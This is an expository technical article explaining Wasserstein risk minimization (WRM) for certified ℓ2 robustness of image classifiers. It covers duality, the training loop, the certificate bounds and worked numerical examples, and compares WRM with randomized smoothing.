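# WRM (Wasserstein risk minimization) as a baseline for certified ℓ2 robustness, compared with randomized smoothing

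## What it means to certify a classifier against ℓ2 perturbations

An image classifier assigns one label from a fixed list to an array of pixel values. A robustness certificate is a proof, for a trained classifier, that input changes below a stated size can worsen its performance only by a limited amount. Wasserstein risk minimization (WRM) and randomized smoothing both provide such guarantees. WRM trains a neural network on worst-case perturbations of its data and bounds the network's average loss when the data shift. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common label, and uses that label's lead to calculate a distance within which the answer for that image cannot change. Both methods usually measure the size of a change by its ℓ2 norm.

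The guarantees address a weakness that ordinary test accuracy does not reveal. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces a well-known case in which a classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after faint noise is added. Formally, x′ is an adversarial example for x if it is within some small distance ε of x and f(x′) ≠ f(x), where f is the classifier.

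*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces research on adversarial perturbations to two independent findings. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by solving a minimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". Adversarial perturbations take little compute to find, but random noise rarely produces one unless the noise is large, so a model can pass every test with random noise and still fail against an attacker. Most of the literature assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture, weights and gradients.

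### How large an ℓ2 perturbation is

A perturbation δ to an image has one entry per pixel value, with pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1. Its ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ2 ball of radius r around an image x contains every x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r. Within this ball, an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a perturbation within radius 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 grey levels (black to white), ten pixels by 80 each, a hundred by 25, or a thousand by 8.

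A norm of 0.5 is half of that. On a 28×28 MNIST digit, a perturbation of this size could shift one pixel by about 127 levels, sixteen pixels by 32 levels each, or all 784 pixels by between 4 and 5 levels. The average MNIST image has a norm of 9.21, so the perturbation is about 5% of the image's norm. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, three per pixel, and spreading the same perturbation evenly across them shifts each by little more than 2 levels, which a person would not notice.

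Four datasets recur in work on ℓ2 robustness.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Values per image | Levels per value, if a norm of 0.5 is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28 greyscale handwritten digits | 10 | 784 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 colour pictures of animals and vehicles | 10 | 3,072 | 2.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64×64 colour photographs | 200 | 12,288 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet | colour photographs, usually cropped to 224×224 | 1,000 | 150,528 | 0.3 |

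The same radius is therefore a fainter change on a larger image, so percentages at radius 0.5 are not directly comparable across rows. Accuracy within a ball also falls as the ball grows, so papers report it at a few fixed radii. Conventional choices such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 are small enough that the right label normally stays the same for a human viewer, but large enough that an undefended network often fails. Cohen and colleagues reported results at radii up to 3.0 on ImageNet.

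Many papers on attacks use the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any one value, and their results are not interchangeable with ℓ2 results. Their usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows every value to change by 8 levels, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

### Training and attacking a network

Standard training is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). A loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on image x with true label y, and ERM means trying to find the weights that minimise the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ). The loss is commonly the cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives less probability to the true label. It replaces the more natural loss, 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, which is not smooth enough for gradient methods. The ERM objective covers only the training images and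 not the points around them, so the network can behave erratically at those points.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to exploit this. The attacker starts at the clean image, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and takes a small step along it, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the step leaves the ℓ2 ball of radius ε, the attacker shrinks the perturbation back to length ε. The attacker then repeats this from the new point for a fixed number of steps. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017), which introduced WRM, used 15 steps and called the method PGM. The loss surface has many local peaks, and PGD may stop at a low one, so an adversarial example may still exist inside the ball when PGD fails to change the label.

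Adversarial training aims to minimise (1/n) Σ max ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), where the maximum runs over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. At each step, the algorithm runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the images that PGD returns. Since PGD only approximates the inner maximum, training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues note. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the exact worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, the most common kind, so running PGD for longer does not solve this in general. WRM replaces the hard limit ε with a penalty on squared distance.

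### Why proofs became attractive

Adversarial training has held up well, but most other early defences did not. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes three sets of failures. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detectors of adversarial inputs. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they disrupted the signal that attacks like PGD follow but did not make the network robust. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences published between 2018 and 2020. Each of these defences had appeared to withstand the attacks its designers tried. The paper adds that even adversarial training scales poorly with model size, protects mainly against the type of perturbation used in training, and reduces accuracy on clean images.

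Cohen and colleagues call this a cat-and-mouse game, and certified defences are an attempt to escape it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) distinguishes a certificate from a reported robust accuracy by what would refute each. A single label-changing perturbation inside the certified radius contradicts a certificate. A reported robust accuracy of 60% allows for failures, so no single failure contradicts it, and the figure doesn't show how vulnerable the most vulnerable images are.

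Their own experiment illustrates the second point. They gave 1% of CIFAR-10 training images the label of the runner-up class, ran adversarial training, and searched for small perturbations that would make the network predict the original label. The search succeeded on 91.1% of the images whose false label the network had learned. A conventional attack with the same ℓ∞ budget succeeded on 36.8% of ordinary images that the network had classified correctly. Mislabelled images are unusually easy to attack because they are surrounded by similar images with correct labels. The gap is therefore better evidence that attack success rates depend on the choice of images than that adversarial training doesn't work.

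### Four measures, one model

Papers on WRM and on smoothing summarise robustness with four different numbers.

Empirical robust accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under one attack of size r. It is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a better attack might find more failures.

Certified accuracy at r is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a proven radius of at least r. It can underestimate the model's true robustness, because most certification methods are conservative and may fail to certify an image whose classification no perturbation of size r could change. For smoothing, the proof also has a small probability of error, which the user sets in advance.

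The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of the certified radii over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against r.

Average worst-case loss is the highest expected loss an adversary can cause by replacing the data distribution P₀ with any distribution P within Wasserstein distance ρ of it. The Wasserstein distance here is the smallest average squared ℓ2 distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other, with labels fixed. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) describes ordinary adversarial training as a special case of this kind of problem. Ordinary adversarial training limits every image to the same maximum distance, whereas a limit on the average lets the adversary move some images far and leave others unchanged.

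Take an invented test set of ten images and one model, and let the radius of interest be 0.5.

| Images | Correct when clean? | Smallest change that flips the label | PGD at radius 0.5 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | yes | 1.2 | fails | 0.75 |
| 5–6 | yes | 0.6 | fails | 0.4 |
| 7 | yes | 0.4 | fails | 0.3 |
| 8–9 | yes | 0.3 | succeeds | 0.2 |
| 10 | no | – | – | 0.6, for the wrong label |

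Clean accuracy is 90%. PGD flips images 8 and 9 but misses the perturbation that would flip image 7, so empirical robust accuracy is 70%, while true robust accuracy is 60%. Only images 1 to 4 are both correct and certified at 0.5, so certified accuracy is 40%. The ACR is (4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.4 + 0.3 + 2 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.45. Image 10 adds nothing to the ACR because the model misclassifies it, and its certificate, though valid, guarantees only that the prediction stays wrong.

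In the worst-case loss, a wrong label counts as 1 and a right one as 0. With ρ = 0.25, the square of 0.5, the adversary can move the 10 images by a total squared distance of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. Image 10 is already wrong. Changing the labels of images 8 and 9 uses 0.09 each, image 7 uses 0.16, and images 5 and 6 use 0.36 each. The remaining 1.44 is exactly enough for one of images 1 to 4. Seven labels are now wrong, so the average worst-case loss is 0.7. If the adversary had to keep every image within 0.5 of its original position, only four would be wrong and the loss would be 0.4. Sinha and colleagues show that, in general, the average loss with each image held to its own ball never exceeds the worst case under the matching limit on average squared distance.

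The same model has thus scored 70%, 40%, 0.45 and 0.7, and these figures are not interchangeable. In practice, the worst-case loss is even harder to interpret. WRM gives an upper bound on it and uses a smooth loss, so the result is not a share of images.

Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* that the distributional measure is more informative, because a certificate for a single image does not guarantee that the label is right or show how the classifier performs over the whole population of inputs. This is a fair criticism of a radius reported alone, but a much weaker one of certified accuracy or ACR, which both give credit only for correct labels. The distributional measure also accounts for shifts that change some images more than others, but it does not identify which images are safe.

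### The name WRM

Sinha and colleagues use the abbreviation WRM without spelling it out. The omission puzzled later readers, and a footnote in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) includes the phrase "not entirely sure what WRM stands for". Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, expand it as "Wasserstein risk minimization". The name fits the method, because "risk" is the statistical term for expected loss and the Wasserstein distance sets how far the data may shift. The phrase "worst-case loss" in descriptions of WRM refers to what the method minimises, not to its name.

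Sinha and colleagues, who introduced WRM, and Cohen and colleagues, who studied randomized smoothing, both describe their methods as certifying robustness, and both use ℓ2 distance. Whether WRM is a natural baseline for smoothing depends on whether it certifies the same thing and on which method does better where both have been measured.

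## The WRM objective and how it is trained

WRM aims to minimise the highest average loss over data distributions near the training data, whereas ERM minimises the average loss on the training data itself. The original WRM objective is intractable for deep networks, so most of the method consists of replacing it with one that gradient steps can optimise. The resulting training loop closely resembles adversarial training, but uses a penalty on distance instead of a fixed radius.

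### The worst nearby distribution

Write W(P, P₀) for the Wasserstein distance between the data distribution P₀ and another distribution P, again with squared ℓ2 distance as the cost and labels fixed. For a budget ρ, the goal is to choose the weights θ to minimise

max { E_P[ℓ(θ; x, y)] : W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ }.

This is a problem in Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation, a field that predates its use on neural networks. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) reviews cases in which the problem has a tractable convex form, including linear regression and linear classification under suitable assumptions. Deep networks make the problem harder for two reasons. First, the maximum runs over all probability distributions on images, which form an infinite-dimensional set, since the adversary may split the weight of one image among many destinations. Second, a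 deep network's loss has many peaks as a function of the image, so the best destination for even a single image is hard to find.

### Duality turns the budget into a price

A duality theorem removes the first obstacle. For an image x₀ with label y and a number γ ≥ 0, the robust surrogate is

φ_γ(θ; x₀, y) = max over x of { ℓ(θ; x, y) − γ‖x − x₀‖₂² }.

Here the adversary may choose any image x but pays γ for each unit of squared distance. The theorem states that

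max { E_P[ℓ] : W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ } = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P₀[φ_γ] }.

*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) proves the result for a wide class of losses and costs. Sinha and colleagues give a less general proof for convex costs.

Half of the theorem says that every choice of γ gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, and this follows from the definition of φ_γ. By that definition, ℓ(x) ≤ φ_γ(x₀) + γ‖x − x₀‖₂² for every pair of images. Averaging this over the optimal transport plan from P₀ to P gives E_P[ℓ] ≤ E_P₀[φ_γ] + γW(P, P₀), and the last term is at most γρ.

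It is harder to prove that the best γ makes the bound exact. Once the objective penalizes distance, the adversary gains nothing by coordinating images or splitting an image's weight among several destinations, so it can send each image to its own best destination. Mathematically, this swaps the order of a maximum and an average. In *A Short and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) show that the two sides are equal if and only if this swap is valid.

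The invented ten-image test set from the previous section shows how γ works as a penalty on squared distance. One image was already wrong. Flipping five others took squared distances of 0.09, 0.09, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.36, and each of the remaining four needed 1.44. With a loss of 1 for a wrong label and a penalty of γ per unit of squared distance, an adversary flips an image only if the squared distance is at most 1/γ. For ρ = 0.25, the minimising penalty is γ = 1/1.44 ≈ 0.694, at which the adversary is indifferent about the last four images. The mean of φ is then (6 − 0.694 × 1.06)/10 ≈ 0.526 and γρ is about 0.174, so the sum is 0.7, the same answer as allocating the budget directly.

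The theorem reduces an infinite-dimensional problem to a search over one number, but *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) notes that it does so only if the mean of φ can be computed. For a deep network, computing that mean still requires finding the global maximum of a complicated function for every image.

### Fixing the penalty

Sinha and colleagues simplify the problem further by giving up the choice of ρ. They fix γ in advance, drop the constant γρ, and minimise the average surrogate over the n training examples:

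F(θ) = (1/n) Σ φ_γ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

The WRM objective equals the maximum over all distributions P of E_P[ℓ] − γW(P, P̂), where P̂ puts weight 1/n on each training image. The worst distribution puts weight 1/n on each image's worst perturbation, so the algorithm can search for each perturbation separately.

With γ fixed, the budget ρ is an outcome of training. After training, one can measure the achieved ρ as the average squared distance between the training images and their worst perturbations, and the certificate in the next section uses this value. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* objects that a fixed γ may suit some budget but is not guaranteed to be near optimal for the one a user wants. The achieved ρ also changes as the weights θ change. A user who needs a particular budget has to train with several values of γ and compare the results.

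One alternative keeps the budget and approximates the worst-case loss instead. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai et al., 2023) bases both attacks and training on how sensitive the loss is to a small budget. In the ℓ2 case, the worst-case loss is roughly the clean loss plus √ρ times the root-mean-square length of the loss gradient. This approximation requires a weaker smoothness assumption than WRM but is reliable only for small budgets.

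### A worked example

Take a single data point z₀ = 1, the loss z²/2 and the cost (z − z₀)², and set γ = 1. The adversary maximises

g(z) = z²/2 − (z − 1)².

The derivative is z − 2(z − 1) = 2 − z, which is zero at z = 2. The second derivative is −1 everywhere, so z = 2 is the only maximum. At this worst point the loss is 2 and the penalty is 1, so φ = 2 − 1 = 1. The point has moved a distance of 1, so the squared distance is ρ = 1. The clean loss at z₀ was 0.5.

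The duality theorem gives the same result starting from a budget of ρ = 1. The most damaging move within that budget is from 1 to 2, where the loss is 2. For γ > 0.5, the surrogate is φ = γ/(2γ − 1), so the dual problem is to minimise γ + γ/(2γ − 1). The minimum is 2, at γ = 1.

Other penalties produce stronger or weaker adversaries.

| γ | Worst point | φ | Squared distance used (ρ) | Loss at the worst point (equals γρ + φ) |
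|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | none | infinite | – | – |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 5.5 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.605 |

As γ grows, φ approaches the clean loss of 0.5 and WRM turns into ERM. When γ is 0.5 or less, the loss rises at least as fast as the penalty, so the adversary can push the point away without limit. For ρ = 0.01, the sensitivity approximation gives 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, close to the exact value of 0.605. For ρ = 1, it gives only 1.5, while the exact value is 2.

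Linear regression behaves the same way. For the squared error loss (y − xᵀθ)², *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) derives a surrogate that equals the loss multiplied by γ/(γ − ‖θ‖₂²) when γ > ‖θ‖₂² and is infinite when γ < ‖θ‖₂². The multiplier grows with the size of the weights, so in this model WRM discourages large weights, much as ordinary regularisation does.

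A classifier's surrogate φ is rarely infinite, because cross-entropy grows more slowly than squared distance. If the slope of the loss with respect to the image never exceeds K, then φ is at most the clean loss plus K²/(4γ). The problem with a small γ in a deep network is instead that the penalised loss still has many local maxima.

### Why a large penalty makes the search easy

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is L-Lipschitz, meaning that ‖∇ₓℓ(x) − ∇ₓℓ(x′)‖₂ ≤ L‖x − x′‖₂ for any two images x and x′. The loss then has an upward curvature of at most L in any direction. Squared distance has an upward curvature of exactly 2 in every direction, so subtracting γ times the squared distance from the loss leaves a curvature of at most L − 2γ.

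If γ > L/2, this curvature is negative everywhere and the penalised loss is strongly concave. It therefore has a single peak, and gradient ascent from the clean image converges to it at a geometric rate. In the worked example L = 1, so the threshold is 0.5, as in the table. Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.5 goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, halving the remaining error each time. After 15 steps it is within 0.00004 of the peak.

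Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ > L because their theory assumes only that the cost has a curvature of at least 1 (1-strong convexity), as half the squared distance does. Their experiments use the full squared distance, for which the threshold is L/2. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition in this second form.

The argument can fail for the squared ℓ∞ norm, which lacks curvature in some directions, so subtracting it may not remove the extra peaks. Sinha and colleagues offer a separate procedure for this case, which they describe as a heuristic.

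### The training loop

The algorithm alternates between perturbing images and updating weights:

1. Draw a training example (x₀, y), or in practice a small batch, and set x = x₀.
2. Take a gradient step on the penalised loss, replacing x with x + η[∇ₓℓ(θ; x, y) − 2γ(x − x₀)], where η is a step size.
3. Repeat step 2 until it has run 15 times.
4. Hold x fixed and update the weights once, replacing θ with θ − α∇_θℓ(θ; x, y), where α is the learning rate.
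5. Return to step 1 with a new example.

The first term in the brackets pushes the image towards higher loss, and the second pulls it back towards the original, more strongly the further it moves. The number 15 comes from the experiments. The theory only requires the search to come within a set tolerance of the maximum.

The weight update treats the worst perturbation as fixed, even though it depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this. The penalised loss has zero gradient in x at its maximum, so a small shift in the maximum's location has no first-order effect on its value.

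We can check this in the worked example by changing the loss to θz²/2, which equals the original loss when θ = 1. The surrogate is then θ/(2 − θ), and its derivative at θ = 1 is 2. The derivative of the loss with respect to θ at the worst point, z = 2, is 2²/2 = 2, the same value. ERM would use the derivative at the clean point, which is 0.5, so WRM takes a step four times as large here.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the loop converges when the loss is smooth in both x and θ and γ exceeds L. After T updates with a suitable constant learning rate,

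average of E‖∇F(θₜ)‖₂² ≤ σ√(8MΔ/T) + 2B²τ/(γ − L).

Δ bounds how far the objective starts above its minimum, σ² bounds the variance of the stochastic gradients, and τ is the tolerance of the inner search. B measures how quickly the weight gradient changes with the image. M measures the smoothness of F and contains a term proportional to 1/(γ − L).

The first term shrinks as 1/√T, so four times as many updates halve it. This is the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on a smooth non-convex loss. The second term does not depend on T and shrinks only with a more accurate inner search. Both terms grow as γ approaches L. Small gradients mean that training approaches a stationary point, which may not be the global minimum. Ordinary training of deep networks has no stronger general guarantee.

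According to the paper's abstract, WRM has "little computational or statistical cost" relative to ERM. The computational part of that claim fits the convergence rate better than the work per update. With 15 inner steps, each update needs about 16 gradient computations per example, while ERM needs one. The PGM baseline also used 15 steps, so WRM takes much more computation than ERM but not obviously more than adversarial training.

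More recent timings are less favourable. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same kind of penalised search, which they call particle ascent, in 1,320 seconds, compared with 659 seconds for adversarial training with a hard ball. These timings depend on the settings chosen for each method, so the factor of two is only a rough guide.

### ReLU and ELU networks

The smoothness condition excludes ReLU networks, the most common type. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, a) for an input a, and its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a = 0. The gradient of the network's loss can jump in the same way, so there may be no finite L and no γ large enough to guarantee a single peak.

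Gradient ascent can miss the true surrogate value even in one dimension. Suppose the loss is max(0, z), with γ = 1 and z₀ = −0.1. The gradient at the starting point is zero, so ascent never moves and returns a penalised loss of 0. The maximum is at z = 0.4, where the loss is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.25, so the true surrogate is 0.15. With γ = 100, ascent also fails from z₀ = −0.001. A larger penalty shrinks both the set of affected points and the error, which stays below 1/(4γ) for this loss, but no penalty eliminates the problem.

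The NP-hardness result for ReLU networks builds on work by Katz and colleagues, who showed how to encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, as the question of whether some perturbation can push the output of a specially constructed ReLU network past a threshold. An efficient method for finding worst-case perturbations in every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT efficiently. The proof applies to perturbations with a separate limit on each pixel. It rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that the search is hard for a typical trained network or under a heavy ℓ2 penalty.

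Smooth activations restore the guarantee. The exponential linear unit (ELU) outputs a when a is positive and eᵃ − 1 when a is negative, and its slope doesn't jump at zero because both pieces have a slope of 1 there. Sigmoid units, which follow an S-shaped curve, are also smooth. A network that uses either activation, with bounded weights and a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, has a finite L, so a large enough γ makes the inner objective concave. With a small γ, the inner objective can still have many peaks.

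Sinha and colleagues compared ELU and ReLU activations on artificial data. They drew points in the plane from a normal distribution, labelled each by whether it lay more than √2 from the origin, and removed points near that circle to separate the classes. They then trained networks with hidden layers of four and two units, using γ = 2. With ELU units, WRM produced a boundary symmetric about the origin and further out than the boundaries from ERM and a simpler form of adversarial training. An outward shift makes sense because 70% of the points belonged to the inner class. With ReLU units, WRM also pushed the boundary outwards, but not symmetrically. These results are consistent with the theory, but networks with six hidden units provide little evidence about how much smoothness matters for image classifiers.

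### Whether the condition holds in practice

Computing L for a real network is hard, so Sinha and colleagues instead checked whether the penalised loss was concave on the data. For MNIST, they trained a small convolutional network with ELU units and set γ to 0.04 times the average image norm of 9.21, or about 0.37. The loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When they halved γ to allow larger perturbations, concavity failed for more than 10% of the images. They acknowledge that with small γ their method becomes a heuristic, like competing methods.

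Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues object more strongly, arguing that any γ large enough to guarantee concavity for a realistic network leaves the adversary almost powerless. Even the Lipschitz constant of the network's output is NP-hard to compute, and known upper bounds for AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, reach the order of 10⁶. WRM needs the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, which is usually even harder to bound.

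A short calculation supports their argument. At the worst perturbation x*, the gradient of the loss equals the gradient of the penalty, so ∇ₓℓ(x*) = 2γ(x* − x₀), and the perturbation has length ‖∇ₓℓ(x*)‖₂/(2γ). If γ exceeds L/2, this length is less than ‖∇ₓℓ(x*)‖₂/L. A very large L therefore permits only tiny perturbations.

The MNIST figure shows that the objection is not decisive for every network. An upper bound of 10⁶ may be far above the true constant, and the curvature near real images may be much milder than the worst case over the input space. But a 98% concavity rate for a small network on greyscale digits is weak evidence about a deep network on colour photographs, and a few non-concave images are enough to invalidate a guarantee that assumes concavity everywhere.

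Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also show how the search can fail when γ is too small. They constructed a loss in the plane with two narrow hills and ran penalised gradient ascent from (−1, 1) and (1, −1) with γ = 3. The points reached different local peaks, at (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00), with a total squared distance of about 36.6. Swapping the destinations would have given the same losses with a total squared distance of about 28.0. The search therefore missed a better solution, because the objective penalises squared distance.

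These errors also affect training. When the loss is convex in the weights, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that the gap between the trained model and the best one is at most an optimisation error that shrinks as 1/√T, plus the average amount by which the inner search falls short of the maximum. They propose also testing, for each image, the points that the search found for other images in the batch, which corrects mistakes like this one but requires more computation.

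### Soft penalty and hard ball

WRM and PGD training differ in how they restrict the adversary:

- PGD training minimises the average over images of max { ℓ(θ; x, y) : ‖x − x₀‖₂ ≤ ε }.
- WRM minimises the average over images of max { ℓ(θ; x, y) − γ‖x − x₀‖₂² }.

Perturbations inside the ball are not penalized, so the adversary typically moves every image the full distance ε. Under WRM's penalty, each image moves in proportion to the loss gradient at its destination, so images with a flat loss hardly move.

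Suppose the worked example has a second data point at z₀ = 2. With γ = 1, the points at 1 and 2 move to 2 and 4. Their losses are 2 and 8, with an average of 5, and the average squared distance is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. A hard ball with the same mean squared distance has a radius of √2.5 ≈ 1.58. It lets the points reach 2.58 and 3.58, where the average loss is about 4.87. The penalised adversary raises the average loss slightly more because it moves the second point farther than the first, and the same distance adds more loss at the second point. In their experiments, Sinha and colleagues likewise set ε² for PGM equal to the average squared distance of WRM's perturbations.

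*A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le et al., 2022) describes WRM as a generalisation of PGD training. PGD's hard ball corresponds to a cost of zero within ε and infinity beyond it. That cost has no curvature inside the ball, so it does not remove spurious local maxima there. WRM is tractable because of its squared-distance cost and large γ, and a general Wasserstein formulation does not guarantee this.

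Both objectives use a smooth loss in place of the count of wrong labels, so neither measures accuracy directly. Le and colleagues prove that this substitution can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose two classifiers are tested on ten images, each with two possible labels. After the worst perturbation, classifier A gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 on every image, while classifier B gives it 0.49 on nine images and 0.99 on the tenth. B has the lower worst-case cross-entropy, 0.64 compared with 0.67 for A, but its robust accuracy is only 10%, compared with 100% for A.

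The theorem holds whether perturbations are bounded for each input or only on average, and it allows gaps even more extreme than this one. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers where, under their attacks, the one with lower cross-entropy had higher classification error. A lower worst-case loss therefore does not establish that one network classifies more perturbed images correctly than another.

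## What WRM's certificate says about a single image

WRM bounds an average loss, but a user needs a proof about an image's label to know whether that image is safe within radius 0.5. Sinha and colleagues give two versions of their bound, one for the population the data come from and one for a fixed test set. The φ values in the second version are enough to calculate a radius for each image, if the search for φ finds the true maximum.

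### The bound for the population

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and M for all weights and all inputs. Theorem 3 of Sinha and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ over the draw of n training examples,

max { E_P[ℓ(θ; x, y)] : W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ } ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σ φ_γ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + εₙ(t).

The inequality holds for all weights θ, budgets ρ and penalties γ at once, so it covers whichever weights training produces. The first two terms on the right are the dual bound from the previous section, computed on the training data. The third, εₙ(t), accounts for the difference between the training sample and the population.

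Part of εₙ(t) is a constant times M√(t/n), which is small for a large dataset. The rest depends on covering numbers, which measure how varied a network's possible loss functions are. The covering number at a given scale is the fewest reference functions needed for every possible loss function to stay within that scale of one of them across all inputs. For a network with d weights and a loss that is Lipschitz in those weights, this second part is on the order of √(d/n).

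A deep network usually has more weights than training examples. With a million weights and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, √(d/n) is about 4.1 before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constants. A classifier that guesses uniformly among the ten digits has a cross-entropy of log 10, or about 2.3. Unless the constants are small, the theorem's upper bound on the loss is therefore higher than the loss from guessing.

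Sinha and colleagues warn that their bounds may be too large for "practical use in security-critical applications". They regard such bounds as evidence that a method will work given enough data, and suggest that complexity measures based on margins might give smaller error terms. Their plots of the certificate, on artificial data and on MNIST, omit εₙ(t). On the artificial data, the plotted certificate nearly equals the worst-case test loss around the budget achieved in training. This supports the first two terms as an estimate but does not test the full bound. Both curves also depend on a penalised gradient search succeeding.

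### The bound for a test set

A claim about a fixed set of images needs no allowance for sampling. Duality holds for any distribution, including P_test, which puts equal weight on each of m test images. This gives inequality 15 of Sinha and colleagues:

WRM's certificate is an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss over all distributions P with W(P, P_test) ≤ ρ. That worst-case loss is at least as large as the average loss over the m test images when each image is perturbed within ℓ2 distance √ρ to maximize its loss, so the certificate bounds this average too: (1/m) Σ max { ℓ(θ; x, yᵢ) : ‖x − xᵢ‖₂² ≤ ρ } ≤ max { E_P[ℓ] : W(P, P_test) ≤ ρ } ≤ γρ + (1/m) Σ φ_γ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

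The left-hand side is the average loss when an attacker may move each image by at most √ρ. The budget ρ is a squared distance, so ρ = 0.25 corresponds to a radius of 0.5. In the middle term, the budget limits only the average squared distance. The right-hand side is the certificate, which a user can calculate for any γ.

Test images can also be used to bound the population mean of φ without covering numbers. If the user fixes γ in advance and does not use the test images to develop the network, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, applies to φ. With 95% confidence, the population mean is at most the test mean plus M√(log 20/(2m)), which is 0.012M for 10,000 images. This margin does not depend on the number of weights, but M can be large for cross-entropy. The paper does not include this argument.

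The quadratic example from the previous section shows how tight the certificate is. With a single point at 1, loss z²/2 and penalty γ = 1, we found φ = 1, so the certificate is ρ + 1. The true worst-case loss is (1 + √ρ)²/2.

| ρ | Certificate with γ = 1 | True worst-case loss | Penalty that gives the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.605 | 5.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
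| 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.75 |

When γ = 1, the adversary uses a budget of ρ = 1, and at that budget both sides equal 2. At ρ = 0.25, the certificate is still valid but too high. The true worst-case loss is a concave curve in ρ, and each penalty γ gives a straight line of slope γ that touches the curve at one point. A user can therefore calculate φ for several penalties without retraining the network and take the lowest line at the chosen budget. Large budgets require small penalties, and the search for φ is least reliable when the penalty is small.

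### Spending an average budget

With ρ = 0.25, the adversary can move every image by 0.5. It can instead move one image in ten by √2.5, or about 1.58, and leave the rest unchanged, or move only one in a hundred by 5, which is more than half the average norm of an MNIST digit. This adversary is stronger than one that must keep every image within 0.5, but a bound against it does not show that any particular image is safe.

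Suppose the certificate for ten images is 0.2. Every image might have a worst-case loss of 0.2 and keep its correct label. Or nine images might have a loss near zero and the tenth a loss of 2, which means the network gives the tenth image's correct label a probability of only 0.14.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) treats the two kinds of budget as members of one family, indexed by an exponent p. Each budget limits the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distances. WRM's budget is the case p = 2, and a separate limit on each image is the case p = ∞. At the same numerical limit, the worst-case loss never increases as p rises.

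Chu also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss that do not require a smooth or Lipschitz loss, so they apply to the plain error rate. For the upper bound, Chu finds the largest increase in loss for any image in the dataset at each distance, takes the smallest concave curve that lies on or above this function, and evaluates the curve at the budget. For the lower bound, Chu treats each image separately and averages the results.

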